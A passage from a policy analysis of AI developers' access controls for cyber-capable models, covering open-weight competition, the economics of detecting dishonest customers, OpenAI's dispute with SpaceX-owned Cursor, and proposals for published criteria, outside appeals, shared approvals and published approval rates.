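Nobody has measured well how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and 2026 estimates differ by task. Stamos told Hendrix that GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was only a couple of percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks, though no security tests of it had yet appeared. He predicted that open-weight Chinese models would be well past Mythos within a year. That month, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos in 6 to 12 months, but its forecast included closed models. RUSI calls the usual claim that open-weight models lag by some months "proof-challenged". It adds that some are close to the best closed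 models on cyber benchmarks, while closed models keep an advantage at the hardest exploitation work.

These estimates suggest a small gap in ordinary coding and perhaps up to a year in writing the most difficult exploits. The longer figure is based on forecasts by people with a stake in the argument, so a developer should test the open-weight models itself before planning a scheme around it.

Switching models is difficult for reasons besides the gap in quality. Stamos pointed out that most companies have no automatic way to move to a backup model and have never tested how their products behave on one. He also passed on advice from Niels Provos, who built much of Google's security infrastructure, that companies should now keep an open-weight model in reserve. If the June restrictions persuaded many firms to do so, later threats of removal became less effective.

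For firms like the example firm, a backup that cuts the cost of leaving from $100,000 to $20,000 raises the share of liars a developer must catch each year from 29% to 67%, as calculated earlier. The table adds the cost of random inspections at $15,000 each. The last row covers the case where every closed developer refuses a firm that one of them has removed, and the firm would lose $160,000 by relying on a weaker open-weight model.

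| What a removed firm can do | Cost of removal, with the lost reward | Detection needed each year | Cost of inspections per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch suppliers for $100,000 | $140,000 | 29% | $4,300 |
| Switch suppliers for $20,000 | $60,000 | 67% | $10,000 |
| Use only a weaker open-weight model | $200,000 | 20% | $3,000 |

An honest firm can also have a financial reason to leave. If the developer requires the controls and offers no reward, the controls cost the firm $40,000 a year more than they save. If the firm moved to a rival that doesn't require them, it would recover a $20,000 switching cost in six months, or a $100,000 switching cost in two and a half years.

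Whether this calls for lighter rules depends on what happens to the risk when the customer leaves. In the earlier example, $3 million of the $4 million that a breach costs other people came from the firm's access to a model that writes exploits. If thieves can download a model that writes them just as well, they gain little by stealing the firm's access. If that eliminated the full $3 million, the controls would save society $40,000 a year and cost $60,000, so the developer should relax them. But some of the $3 million would remain, because a stolen account also gives the thief free computing and a false identity. If at least $1 million remains, the controls are worth keeping.

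If the firm instead moves to another closed developer with an equally dangerous model and no requirements, all the risk moves with it, and the first developer loses a $300,000 customer for being careful. Common rules make more sense here, since lighter ones would reward the least careful developer. The risk to patients' records or a list of hospitals' unrepaired flaws also largely moves with the firm, because a thief can copy them whichever model it uses. Only a law could also cover a firm that has moved to an open-weight model.

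Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, after its own models went offline while comparable ones stayed on sale. RUSI argues that a shared standard would help developers resist political pressure, because a government could no longer negotiate with each company separately. But Stamos thinks rules for the core models will achieve little while open-weight models exist, and would start by regulating companies whose consumer products hurt people.

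Common rules also make mistakes more harmful. Most of the applicants rejected in the earlier base-rate example were honest, and a shared blacklist would bar them from every developer that used it. Developers can agree on the same minimum controls and still decide separately whom to admit.

### Cursor and access as competitive power

In August 2026, OpenAI showed how much a developer's trust in a customer can matter. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor with models from 12 November.

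OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had copied OpenAI's models through distillation. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice allowed, 76 days, but said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

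These are reasonable grounds for a review. A new owner can change how a customer behaves, and this one controlled a company that had admitted copying. But OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. The research firm IDC (2026) argued that the withdrawal made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so Cursor could have survived the loss, but programmers who preferred OpenAI's models would have been worse off.

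OpenAI never carried out the threat. When the 12 November deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced an agreement that keeps its models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra, the model OpenAI had said Cursor would not get. OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of its models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

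The owner was the same in December as in August, so something else had changed. The new protections may have dealt with OpenAI's worry about copying. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays two other explanations that TechCrunch offered only as guesses. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and SpaceX may have wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Outsiders don't know what the protections are, so they can't tell whether OpenAI reversed its decision because a security problem was fixed or because a negotiation succeeded.

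Even under the original plan, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices. OpenAI would then have had a direct contract with each of them. But the models' answers would still have passed through SpaceX's editor, so it is unclear how well the plan would have prevented copying.

A certification scheme could have made the dispute easier to judge. OpenAI would have had to name the rule it thought might be broken, say what evidence it would accept and apply the same test to any other customer that had changed owners. SpaceX could have answered with, for example, an outside check that no output from OpenAI's models had entered Grok's training data. Small customers need such a procedure more than SpaceX does, because they have no data centres to bargain with.

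### Published criteria and a cheap route for individuals

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse is open to those the tiers disadvantage. Published criteria help small firms judge their chances and let outsiders see whether a developer has applied its own rules. Dishonest applicants can read them too, but a developer can reduce this problem by publishing what an applicant has to prove while keeping its methods for detecting forgeries private.

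People who work alone will still fail criteria written for companies. A developer could offer individuals a separate route based on a government identity document, a hardware key, a year or more of public work on known software, and references from two people who have worked with the applicant. If a reviewer needs two hours at $60 an hour, each application costs the developer $120, so the developer could afford to charge applicants nothing.

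Someone with a public record of useful work can still be dishonest. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had planted it after about two years of useful work that earned him control of the project. He might well have passed the test above. The individual route should therefore begin with defensive work. For anything stronger, the maintainer could receive a list of flaws instead of access to the model, as users of Claude Security do.

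### Deadlines and partial access

Applicants also need to know when they will get an answer. Anthropic publishes review targets, but these are of little use if nothing happens when reviewers miss them. If a decision on defensive access is late, the applicant could get provisional approval for 30 days. Automatic approval would be reckless for the offensive tiers, so a senior reviewer should instead take over late cases and give the applicant a new date.

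Deadlines can also hurt the applicants they are meant to protect, because a reviewer with one day left may refuse a puzzling application to clear the queue. Developers should count refusals made close to the deadline, and allow one extension when the reviewer names a piece of evidence that is missing.

Applicants lose less by waiting if they can use a lower tier in the meantime, as Anthropic already allows. A hospital's security team can analyse malware under Defense Access while it waits for permission to test exploits. The lower tier does not help a testing firm whose client wants a test attack next week. A developer could offer that firm temporary access for one contract, limited to the client's systems and ending on the last day of the test. It should not offer this access if it suspects the applicant's identity is false.

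### Appeals outside the company and shared approvals

An applicant who competes with the developer has little reason to trust an appeal that the developer hears. A panel of outside security experts with no financial interest in either side could hear it instead, with access to the application and the reasons for refusal. At three hours per case and $60 an hour, hearing all 585 rejected applicants in the earlier example would cost about $105,000. The panel could require the developer to reconsider, or to give written reasons if it still refuses. It could not overturn a government directive. To challenge one, the applicant would need a court or an agency that publishes its reasons.

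Under mutual recognition, developers accept one another's checks, so an applicant to three developers would prove its identity and login controls only once. Suppose each developer wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants and wrongly approves 10% of malicious ones, and their errors are independent. If one developer's approval counts at all three, only about one honest applicant in 8,000 would be rejected by all of them. But a malicious applicant would have a 27% chance of being approved by at least one, which would give it access to all three.

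Developers can get most of the benefit with less risk by recognising only the parts of one another's certifications that rarely depend on judgement, such as a company's registration and its use of hardware keys. Each developer would still decide for itself whether the proposed work justifies access to offensive capabilities. Developers should share refusals only for proven fraud or misuse, and only after the applicant has had a chance to appeal.

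### Publishing the rates

Developers should publish how many applicants they approve, how long decisions take and how often an appeal reverses them, broken down by type of applicant.

| | Large companies | Individuals and small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 400 |
| Approved at first decision | 900 (90%) | 240 (60%) |
| Median wait | 6 days | 31 days |
| Appeals | 50 | 80 |
| Reversed on appeal | 5 (10%) | 48 (60%) |

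Smaller applicants may be approved less often because their evidence is weaker, so the gap in approval rates would not prove unfairness. The reversals are more worrying because they show that the first reviewers made many more mistakes about small applicants. The long wait could be due to missing documents or a queue that puts large accounts first, so the developer should report separately how long it spent waiting for the applicant.

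A developer could raise its approval rate by discouraging weak applicants from applying, so it should also count the applications that people start and abandon. Separate figures for foreign applicants and for competitors would also be useful. The developer could test its reviewers by giving two of them the same file, with the applicant's name, size and country removed from one copy.
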